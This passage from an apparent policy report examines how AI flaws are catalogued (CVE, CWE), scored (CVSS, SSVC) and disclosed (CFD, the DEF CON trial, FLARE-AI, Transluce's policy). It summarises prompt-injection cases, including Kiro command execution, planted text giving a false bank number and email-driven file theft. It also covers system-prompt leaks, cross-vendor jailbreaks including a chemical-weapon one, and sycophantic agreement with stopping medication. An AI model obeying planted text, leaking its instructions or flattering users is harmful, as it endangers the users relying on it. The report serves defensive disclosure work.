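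Assigning an identifier to a flaw in a particular model allows more specific advice. Someone defending against a T-shirt printed to fool a camera system could require uniforms and have people enforce the rule, or switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools a heat sensor is much harder to make than a printed shirt. For gradient descent in general, CERT/CC could only list the layers where a defence might be added.

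The drawback of assigning CVE identifiers to trained models is the number of entries. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have an open identifier from the start. They expected far more identifiers for models than for algorithms, but no more than several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 assigned for all products in 2019. They seem to have assumed that numbering authorities would assign identifiers to the popular models and ignore most of the rest.

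Someone would also have to decide which copies count as the same model. Faster R-CNN's creators, for example, wrote it in one programming language and later released a version in another, and other developers rebuilt it for several machine-learning frameworks. Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers might share fewer models if each release earned them a public black mark they didn't know how to remove.

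The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, opposes assigning CVE identifiers to models in nearly all cases. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an identifier would almost always only restate that all models are open to a certain kind of attack, rather than help users of a particular model find and repair the problem. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned to contain a backdoor, because users can then identify the bad file.

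This practical argument is good and resembles the CERT/CC dissent. NVIDIA also argues, less convincingly, that a model under attack is performing as designed, so the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or detect malicious input. But curl's faulty code also did exactly what its programmers had written, and it was a vulnerability because of what an attacker could do with it. The CVE definition likewise covers any conditions that let someone violate a security policy. Applications also can't always detect malicious input. CERT/CC warned in VU#425163 that defences which process the input before it reaches the model fail against an attacker who expects them.

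### What receives an identifier in 2026

The current rulebook forbids numbering authorities to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and it lists AI and machine learning as examples. A vendor therefore can't refuse an identifier just because the flaw is in an AI product. Under another rule, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method generally isn't a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An authority could use this rule to exclude the many jailbreaks that get past imperfect filters, although a finder might reply that a particular filter is fundamentally ineffective. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules advise it to assign an identifier.

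The CVE Program has also been preparing guidance for AI. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the program's AI working group to August 2024. CVE Board minutes (2025) describe the group's draft playbook for companies that release AI products, which covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group had found that most problems arise in applications of AI rather than in the models. Board members wanted precise guidance on how to tell vulnerabilities from weaknesses, a distinction that had divided CERT/CC's staff five years earlier.

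Vendors usually get the first chance to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, and they differ on which flaws qualify. Under its policy, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. In November 2026, by contrast, Amazon gave an identifier to a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding service, even though it had already repaired the service and customers didn't have to do anything.

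If a flaw is public and the vendor refuses to assign it an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that body must direct another authority to assign the identifier. A policy like OpenAI's therefore doesn't necessarily determine whether a public flaw gets one.

A public page for *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the CWE category for one form of prompt injection, includes Amazon's entry for a flaw involving its Kiro agent. An outsider could run commands in a customer's coding environment through crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user, but only when the agent used certain models. Amazon named five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The flaw's identifier is assigned to Kiro Web rather than to any of the models.

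Another entry on the page concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant could be made to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a numbering authority, assigned the entry's identifier. Microsoft normally won't pay for reports of this kind of leak in Copilot, so a flaw can qualify for a catalogue number even though many vendors would not reward it.

In early December 2026, the page listed 32 CVE records. At least one seems to be there by mistake, since it describes a flaw in an IBM operating system with no apparent connection to language models. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs, which suggests that most CVEs in AI products are for other kinds of flaw. That would fit the observation in CWE's AI category that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities are weaknesses found in most kinds of software.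 But the comparison is rough, because authorities can choose a different weakness label or apply the wrong one.

CWE has also moved towards what the CERT/CC dissenters wanted. In 2020 it had one entry for attacks that slightly alter a model's input, and Spring and colleagues thought it needed at least ten more to cover the known ways of attacking machine learning. It now has a category and a separate view for AI weaknesses. These give developers and researchers a common name for a type of flaw, but an administrator can't use them to find out which machines are affected.

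CERT/CC can publicise a flaw in model behaviour through its own notes, without waiting for a CVE identifier. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak of ChatGPT. Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two techniques that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC called the techniques low in severity on their own but saw a greater risk in how widely they worked.

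This time CERT/CC had companies to notify, and it contacted seven. DeepSeek replied that the report described a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. The note has no statement from the other six, although CERT/CC says various vendors changed their services to block the techniques. A shared number can therefore help CERT/CC coordinate a response even when vendors disagree about what to call the flaw.

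### How one flaw earns two severity scores

CVSS scores a flaw by how easily someone can exploit it and how much damage would follow. The base score is meant to reflect a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues found this hard to judge for gradient descent, because developers use it in so many kinds of product. They considered a network attack on a classifier that controls a vehicle, which could cause a crash. In a photo-tagging application, the same algorithm flaw has much milder consequences, such as a few mislabeled pictures. The table shows the CVSS version 3.1 ratings for both cases and the number the formula assigns to each rating.

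| Measure | Vehicle | Photo tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | None (0) | None (0) |
| Integrity loss | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) |
| Availability loss | High (0.56) | None (0) |

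"Scope" records whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. It does in the vehicle, where a wrong classification changes how the car moves.

The first four ratings determine exploitability, which is the same in both cases:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

CVSS then combines the three losses into one figure, 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the vehicle, this gives 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.8064. The formula for changed scope turns that figure into an impact:

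7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)^15 = 5.76

When scope has changed, CVSS adds impact to exploitability and multiplies the sum by 1.08. With an impact of 5.76 and an exploitability of 3.89, the result is 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

For photo tagging, the combined loss is 0.22. The simpler formula for unchanged scope gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Adding exploitability gives 5.30, and the CVSS score, which is always rounded up to one decimal place, is 5.3. That is rated medium, while 10.0 is critical.

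Spring and colleagues doubted that a score of 10.0 was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. The score also combines the worst features of different deployments. The crash comes from a Tesla demonstration that used stickers on a road, which someone has to place in person. Changing only the attack vector, from network to physical (0.20), lowers the vehicle's score to 7.3.

CVSS lets deployers calculate an environmental score that reflects their own circumstances. That would help the owner of the photo application, if the owner knew enough about the model to calculate it. It wouldn't help someone setting priorities from a list of published base scores, where the two applications would share one identifier and one score. Assigning identifiers to models instead of algorithms wouldn't solve this either, because people use the same model for different purposes. Spring and colleagues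 expected most trained models to score above 9.0 under worst-case reasoning, which would make the scores nearly useless for deciding what to repair first.

### Newer ways to rank AI flaws

CVSS version 4.0 separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to other systems, and lets the scorer record that an attack needs particular conditions. Amazon scored the Kiro flaw 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0, where it recorded that special conditions had to be present. The REMS flaw's score instead rose, from 4.3 to 5.3. Two organisations that rank flaws by score could therefore rank the same AI flaw differently just because they use different versions.

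Microsoft uses severity ratings for AI that grade prompt injection by what the attacker gains, but they apply to its own products. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that adjusts a CVSS score for features of AI agents such as autonomy and access to tools. Neither the Kiro record nor the REMS record includes a score from that system.

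Spring and colleagues proposed a more fundamental change in 2020. Their Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the single score with a decision for each organisation. The organisation answers a short series of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how a successful attack would affect its work and people's safety. The answers lead to an action, such as repairing the flaw immediately or leaving it until the next scheduled update. Vendors and deployers follow different series of questions because they make different decisions.

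SSVC suits a flaw like VU#425163 because nobody has to imagine a worst case for every possible product. A carmaker would consider its own vehicles and might act at once, while the photo company could reasonably wait. The method requires each organisation to understand how it uses the model, and two careful organisations may still disagree about how much harm to expect.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, already uses this approach for some AI products. It added SSVC answers to the records for Kiro and REMS. For Kiro, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that the attack could not readily be automated, and that the technical impact was total. For REMS, it recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed and that the technical impact was partial. These answers describe only the flaw, so deployers still have to answer the questions about their own work.

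Numbering authorities don't commonly provide SSVC answers, according to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The pilot recommends that its participants, AI companies that find flaws in other people's software, use a language model to attempt the analysis. Better ranking is increasingly needed as AI tools find more bugs. Participants in a forum reported by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk, and that exposure and an organisation's circumstances are increasingly important.

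### Finding the products that contain a model

A score or a decision is useful only to an organisation that knows it has the affected model. Security teams already struggle to track the software libraries inside the products they buy. A software bill of materials, a list of components that a product's maker gives to customers, partly addresses this. Models and learning algorithms are harder to track because vendors of commercial products rarely reveal which ones they use. Spring and colleagues expected some vendors to argue that this information was a trade secret, but thought the argument would be less likely to succeed where people have a strong legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

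Automated scanners wouldn't solve the problem, because they probably can't easily tell how a model inside a closed product was trained. Spring and colleagues expected staff to add this information to their inventories mostly by hand. If nobody did, organisations might never match the CVE identifiers for flaws in algorithms to the systems they were running, and assigning the identifiers would have no practical effect.

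Two widely used formats for component lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and training data, but vendors still have to fill them in and keep them current. When customers adapt a model to their own data, the adapted version may keep the original's flaw under a new name.

An affected model can be missed even when the vendor names it, as in the Kiro record. Amazon names the five models in its written description, but the machine-readable part of the record lists only Kiro Web as affected, so an administrator who searched that part for GLM-5 would not find the entry. The record also gives a range of dates, from 18 May to 30 October 2026, instead of the version numbers that are normal for installed software. Customers need to know which model the agent was running at the time to work out from those dates whether past work was exposed.

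## Reporting processes designed for AI flaws

Some researchers have designed reporting processes specifically for AI flaws, because a catalogue number doesn't help a finder whose report no vendor will accept. The two most detailed designs are coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD), proposed in 2024, and FLARE-AI, which appeared in 2026. CFD is mainly a way to decide whether a report is valid. FLARE-AI is an online form meant to get one report to every organisation that needs it.

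### Judging a model by its own documentation

People expect machine-learning systems to make mistakes, so it is hard to say when a mistake deserves a report. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. If users report spam that the filter missed, even thousands of emails, the vendor may only need to add them to the training data. If a finder describes an easy way to get past the filter, the vendor may have to change how it works. Developers also consider some outputs unacceptable even if they occur only once.

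Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Under this definition, nobody can identify a flaw until the vendor has written down what the model is for. The vendor would do this in an extended model card. Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance and limitations.

The "intent" part of the card describes what the system should do, with measurable targets where possible. For example, the maker of a malware detector might state that the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless files and misses 10 per cent of malicious ones. The "scope" part mainly lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not solve within the next year. If a vendor states there that its language model has no protection against prompt injection, finders can't report prompt injection as a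 flaw.

The card must cover the whole system, not just the model. A language model may be able to produce hate speech, and its own card may document this. But if the vendor adds a filter and states in the system's card that the filter blocks hate speech, then any hate speech that regularly gets through contradicts that card.

A finder submits a set of inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs contradict the card. One example is enough to file a report, which then goes through up to three stages:

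1. In triage, the vendor checks that the examples show what the finder says they show. If they don't, it rejects the report on technical grounds.
2. In review, the vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contradicts the stated intent. It can also ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds, if the examples seem unrepresentative.
3. In adjudication, a finder who disagrees with a rejection appeals to a panel of independent experts.

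Suppose a finder submits 40 malicious files that the malware detector missed. Whether they reveal a flaw depends on how many files the finder tested and how difficult those files were. If the finder tested 400, the miss rate is the 10 per cent that the vendor admitted to. If the finder tested 80, the miss rate is 50 per cent, which looks like a flaw. But the finder may have chosen 80 unusually difficult files, and the vendor may be the only one with enough data to show how the detector performs on ordinary ones.

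The panel can ask the vendor for that data and examine it in confidence, even if it is too sensitive to show the finder. If the data doesn't refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection, and the vendor should then start work on it. Cattell and colleagues compare this to the CVE Program's procedure for disputes and to the mediation that bounty platforms offer. They expect finders and vendors to settle most reports without the panel.

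Software would do part of the checking by rerunning the finder's examples to confirm the behaviour and then adding them to the vendor's own tests. After the vendor accepted a report, the software would keep rerunning the examples at intervals, because a problem that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next. This would help with vendors' common complaint that they can't reproduce what a finder saw. But rerunning an example can't settle whether an answer is biased or harmful, and a model that passes the saved examples may still fail on similar ones.

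People also use general-purpose models for things the vendor never listed. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, under which the vendor would have to add a use to the card and accept reports about it once it passes a threshold, such as a percentage of users. If a finder reports harm from a use that isn't on the card yet, the panel would decide whether the use is common and how serious the harm is. It could recommend telling the public even if the flaw remained out of scope. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold, and often only the vendor knows how many people use its model for a given purpose.

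The main weakness of CFD is that vendors write the standard by which others judge them, so a vendor that promises little in its model card leaves finders little to report. Cattell and colleagues found the card for one model from the French company Mistral too sparse for the process to work, although they accepted that Mistral meant other developers to build on that model before deploying it. Vendors would also have to adopt the process voluntarily.

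### The trial at DEF CON

CFD had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports over two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

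The organisers deliberately made claims on the model card that OLMo could not meet. The card said that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard prevented harmful ones. Participants had to show that a claim was false, and the judges considered whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. The organisers' software logged every prompt and response, so participants could not mislead the judges by submitting only the failures.

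Most participants who submitted reports tried to get past WildGuard. The judges sent most reports back at the first check because the problem was not significant enough. Usually, the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure. One working demonstration is often enough to prove a vulnerability in ordinary security work, but the judges wanted evidence of systematic failure, which took many more prompts and some understanding of statistics.

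To keep people interested, the judges changed the rules during the event and began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single prompts at the end of the first day. One security engineer disliked both the original standard and the later change, but he kept talking to the judges and won several $500 awards, earning $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend that vendors offer a limited number of these small rewards.

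Some of the trouble came from preparing the event in three months with four separate pieces of software. Participants had no way to label outputs as safe or unsafe, so they described their judgements in free text. When the judges spot-checked the data, they found several reports whose arguments did not match the evidence. They also found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, rather than blocking the answer. Many reports were therefore at least partly about this setting, which participants could not see.

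A policy researcher instead tested whether OLMo would give legal advice. It did so readily, and some of the advice was wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to say that OLMo was not suitable for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up.

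They give no measurements to support this. The new sentence on the card didn't stop OLMo from answering legal questions. It can help a company that reads the card before choosing a model, but not a user who never sees it. Under CFD, a vendor can resolve a contradiction between a model and its card by changing either one, and changing the card is much cheaper.

The trial also didn't properly test independent judgement, which is the main protection that CFD offers finders. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom served as judges, describe a panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, with volunteers who took the participants' side in discussions. *FLARE-AI* describes the panel as independent, which doesn't fit the judges' account.

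A permanent programme would need a wider range of experts. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. They could consult lawyers and other specialists on the spot, and most participants were hackers with similar interests, but reports from the general public might concern medicine, local politics or religious customs. McGregor and colleagues suggest that vendors who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting it and training their models to refuse it.

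### One form for many recipients

CFD doesn't help a finder who can't work out where to send a report. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is software that does part of this job. Its designers, led by researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and the AI company Hugging Face, began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. These included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forms from security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, and public databases of AI incidents. *FLARE-AI* describes five problems with them:

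- Finders often don't know that a channel exists. Many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways. Finders have to read the rules closely and may still be unsure whether a report qualifies.
- The forms range from seven fields, for OpenAI's bounty, to 53, for a MITRE database. Most still leave out details that developers need, such as whether the finder reached the model through its own website or through another company's product.
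- Recipients rarely pass reports on. The researchers found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.
- Few systems explain what to do about images of child sexual abuse and other material that is illegal to possess. A finder who attaches such material as evidence may be committing a crime.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from safety organisations, incident databases, bounty platforms and similar bodies. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

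Finders wanted a short form, but the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. The team settled on six required fields and up to 30 in total, many of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. Some academics pointed out that a model's tendency to flatter users might seem minor in one conversation but be serious across a society. The team therefore added separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

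The form has eight steps. In the first, the finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The other two answers determine whether the report concerns an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard (conditions that might lead to harm).

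In the second step, the finder identifies the affected system and can leave contact details. The following steps cover the harm, the evidence, how to reproduce the problem, which of the vendor's policies it may violate, and whether the finder plans to publish. In the eighth step, the finder downloads the report in a format that other organisations' software can process, and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI uses the earlier answers to suggest developers, coordinators and databases. It doesn't keep a collection of reports, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing details of many unrepaired flaws at once.

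*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration. Anyone can use it to write a report. But at that stage it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them, so a finder had to download the report and send it to any others.

FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC, among other organisations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC staff review the reports they receive through it, contact affected companies if necessary and can issue CVE identifiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several of the advising organisations have committed to connecting their own systems. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws repaired faster. The designers have left future researchers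 to measure whether people report more flaws or recipients process them more quickly.

### One flaw in four models and a product

Suppose a finder discovers that text planted on a web page can make a company's AI model give readers a false phone number for their bank. The same text works on models from three other companies. A retailer's shopping assistant, built on the first model, has the same problem.

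Today, the finder may have to contact all five companies separately, which means finding five addresses, checking five sets of rules and filling in up to five different forms. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The finder could instead ask CERT/CC to coordinate, as it did for two shared jailbreaks in 2025, but many AI researchers don't know this is possible.

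The table compares these options with the two new designs. The FLARE-AI column assumes that all the companies have agreed to receive its reports.

| Task | Today | CFD | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing reports | Five, or one to CERT/CC | Five, each based on a different card | One |
| Providing evidence | Whatever each recipient requires | Examples that contradict each card | Six required fields, with more detail optional |
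| Identifying the retailer | The finder or CERT/CC | The finder | The finder, or CERT/CC if it takes the case |
| Responding to a rejection | Publish, or ask a coordinator for help | Appeal to an independent panel | No appeal, but other recipients have the report |

CFD would require the most work from the finder. The planted text might succeed half the time on one model and one time in twenty on another, so the finder would need to test each separately. If the first company's card excludes prompt injection but the retailer promises protection against it in its own card, the same behaviour is a flaw in the shopping assistant but not in the underlying model. The retailer would then have to act, even though it can't change the model. However, the finder could appeal if a company dismissed the report.

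FLARE-AI would save the most effort, but it couldn't find the retailer automatically. Its designers postponed work on flaws that spread from one company's model to another company's product. The finder may not know about the shopping assistant either, since companies often don't say which models they use. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, who advised the project, told Carnegie Mellon University that reporters usually notice a problem in one system and don't check every vendor and integrator for the same weakness. She expects CERT/CC to do that checking once it receives a report.

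The finder's position is worse if the flaw is a jailbreak that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties leave it unclear whether a finder may warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic has since opened a separate channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement, and Anthropic explicitly lets finders tell other vendors.

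AI companies could also warn each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much its members share. Without that figure, someone who finds a flaw can't safely assume that telling one company will alert the others.

Better delivery also doesn't guarantee a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may have a legal reason to stay silent, because a record that they knew about a danger could later help someone sue them. They offer no direct evidence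 that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also have been due to an understaffed team, and a standard form wouldn't have helped much in either case.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify all the affected companies at the same time, and pay finders from a fund the companies contribute to. It would also publish how long each company took to make repairs. The clearinghouse would combine the outside judgement of CFD with the wide distribution of FLARE-AI. Like both of them, it would need AI companies to cooperate.

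### The case for using existing channels

Many security specialists would treat the false phone number as an ordinary vulnerability. Under CERT/CC's definition, a flaw is a vulnerability if it lets someone violate a security policy, whether the cause is a memory error or planted text. In 2021, Dempsey and Grotto took the same position on attacks on AI. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the large security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise recommends adding AI standards to the CVE Program.

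A separate process for AI flaws would need its own trained staff, vendor contacts and procedure for flaws that affect many products, all of which CERT/CC already has. It would also give finders one more place to consider reporting to, and the FLARE-AI survey found that they already have too many.

This position is stronger now than it was in 2024. Cattell and colleagues argued that existing institutions had little experience with machine learning, and noted that MITRE recognised only two CVE identifiers for flaws of this kind. The 2026 *FLARE-AI* paper repeats that figure, but it is out of date. CWE's page for just one form of prompt injection lists far more.

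CERT/CC's experience partly supports both sides. The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, set up a response team for AI security in 2023. The team's leaders shared their first lessons at a security conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. CERT/CC also publishes a list of difficulties it has met with AI and other new technologies. Developers of AI systems often greatly underestimate how hostile the outside world will be. When they build on other companies' models, they often have no plan for handling flaws found later.

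New vendors are also often surprised when a stranger reports a vulnerability. CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance, and says its staff have to repeat arguments that the software industry settled long ago.

CERT/CC began this list after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and later realised that many of the same difficulties applied to AI. This suggests that many of them arise because the industry is young and inexperienced. AI vendors can learn to answer their email and take hostile users seriously without a new process. But CERT/CC also found that expectations about disclosure were less clear among AI developers than elsewhere, and experience alone may not solve that.

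### Flaws that don't fit

The existing channels work less well when nobody has attacked the system. Suppose the model invents the false phone number without any planted text. The reader gets the same wrong answer, but nobody has violated a security policy, and most vendors' security teams would reject the report. Similarly, no attacker had tricked the chatbots that invented the cases lawyers cited, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered.

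Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, follows ordinary security practice for exploitable vulnerabilities with a feasible technical fix, including the most severe jailbreaks. It classes most other problems with model behaviour separately as "behavioral flaws". CERT/CC could in theory also handle behavioral flaws, but its staff specialise in security, and handling a wrong answer about medicine or law requires a different kind of expert. FLARE-AI can at least record such a problem as a hazard and send it to a developer's safety team or an incident database.

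Flaws without an owner are a weaker argument for a separate process, because neither CFD nor FLARE-AI would give them an owner. No company could write a model card for gradient descent, the training method in Spring and colleagues' thought experiment, so CFD would have nothing to judge it against. FLARE-AI could send a report about it to hundreds of developers without making any of them responsible. If a flaw has several owners, as the false phone number does, a coordinator can bring them together, and CERT/CC has far more practice at this than anyone who has worked on the new designs.

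CFD is most useful when the right policy is unclear. An AI company may say that its image generator is free of demographic bias without explaining what that means. It could mean that pictures of doctors match the proportions of men and women in the profession, in the country or in the world. Under CFD, the company would have to choose and publish a measure. A finder could then test the images against it, and a panel could decide whether a small difference matters.

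Even a detailed card can contain conflicting aims. A company might promise that its moderation system treats political parties equally and removes all harassment. If one party's supporters harass people more often, the system can't remove all harassment while removing the same number of posts from each side. The panel would have to decide which promise matters more, and some people would see either decision as political. The judges at DEF CON had a similar problem with harmful content, because material that is illegal or taboo in one country may be acceptable in another.

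The best arrangement is probably to keep the existing coordinators for attacks on AI systems and create separate standards for flaws that involve no attacker. FLARE-AI already does something similar, accepting both kinds of report and sending security problems to CERT/CC. But when a system gives a harmful answer that nobody provoked, the vendor usually still decides whether its own product has a flaw. CFD's independent panel was meant to change that, but the DEF CON trial left final decisions with the vendor's side.

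## When a flaw is made public

A finder can publish a flaw whether the vendor accepts the report, rejects it or never answers, so the remaining question is when to publish. Security staff call the agreed period of secrecy before publication an embargo. Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, describes it as a temporary head start for defenders, because the vendor can write and test a repair before attackers learn about the flaw.

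If several vendors share the flaw, an embargo also protects the slower ones. Outsiders can study the first vendor's fix and work out that another product has the same weakness, as jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) explains, so the vendors agree to release their fixes together.

Keeping a flaw secret is hard work for the volunteers who maintain free software, as *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) describes. They must remember who knows what about each bug. They can't put the fix in the public copy of the code, where automatic tests would normally run on it, or ask outside reviewers to check it. Large companies employ teams that do nothing else, but Bressers says even they often make mistakes.

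An embargo on publishing a flaw is justified only if a fix is possible, other people are unlikely to find the flaw soon, and the vendor uses the time. If the chance that an attacker independently finds the flaw is 0.1 per cent each day, the chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 9 per cent. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, the chance is about 60 per cent over 90 days and 26 per cent over 30 days. But a shorter embargo helps only if the fix also arrives sooner. If the vendor still needs 90 days, publishing on day 30 leaves users exposed for 60 days to every attacker who reads the disclosure.

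### Deadlines in software and habits in machine learning

Without a deadline, a vendor could put off the repair indefinitely. The customary limit for ordinary software has been 90 days. Stanley's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) gives 90 days as the maximum for the large open-source projects whose reports he coordinates, and Anthropic has used the same limit for flaws it finds in other people's software.

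Machine-learning researchers have often published attacks without warning anyone. They treat a new attack as a research result and publish it when the paper is ready. Many early attacks worked against a general method or a research model, so the researchers had no vendor to warn and no customers to protect. For example, the researchers who broke defensive distillation showed their colleagues that a published defence didn't work, and waiting would only have let more people rely on it. Even CERT/CC notified no vendors before it published its note on gradient descent in 2020.

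That habit is harder to defend now that people connect language models to their email and files. But simply adopting the 90-day custom would also be a mistake, because some flaws in models have no known fix, and keeping such a flaw secret for 90 days mostly leaves users uninformed.

### A disclosure rule that asks whether a fix exists

The policy that Transluce adopted in August 2026 treats the two situations differently. It classes a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if three conditions hold:

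- The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw before telling the public. For publicly available systems, it generally publishes within 60 days of that notice, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. If the flaw probably affects other companies' systems, Transluce may warn those companies too.

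An assistant might follow an instruction planted in an email and send the user's files to a stranger. Nobody wants this behaviour, a thief could profit from it immediately, and the vendor could make the assistant ask the user before sending anything to a new address. Transluce would therefore notify the vendor first. If it did so on 1 March, it would normally publish by 30 April.

The confirmation step would block the theft but wouldn't stop the model from obeying planted text, so a strict reader might call it a mitigation and say that no fix exists. Transluce would presumably still give notice, since the vendor could protect users during the 60 days.

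A chatbot may flatter its users so much that it agrees when one of them proposes to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Transluce lists it among the "behavioral flaws" for which it decides case by case whether to give the developer notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during a reasonable waiting period, and whether secrecy would make the public safer in the meantime.

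For the flattering chatbot, all three considerations favour publishing without delay. No single change is known to remove the tendency, so the developer probably couldn't repair it in two months. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the chatbot flatters people, while a patient or clinic that knew could choose another product. If the problem had instead come from one recent update that the developer could reverse in a day, a short notice period would make sense.

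Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of the few safeguard weaknesses severe enough to count as security vulnerabilities. But a developer may have no feasible fix for one, and it would then fail the policy's third condition. A separate exception addresses much of the danger by letting Transluce withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Transluce notes that this matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can patch everywhere.

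Transluce may also publish without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. The first condition could apply widely, since Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of AI vendors had no public reporting channel. Contracts that give Transluce special access to a system may override Transluce's own disclosure policy and delay publication.

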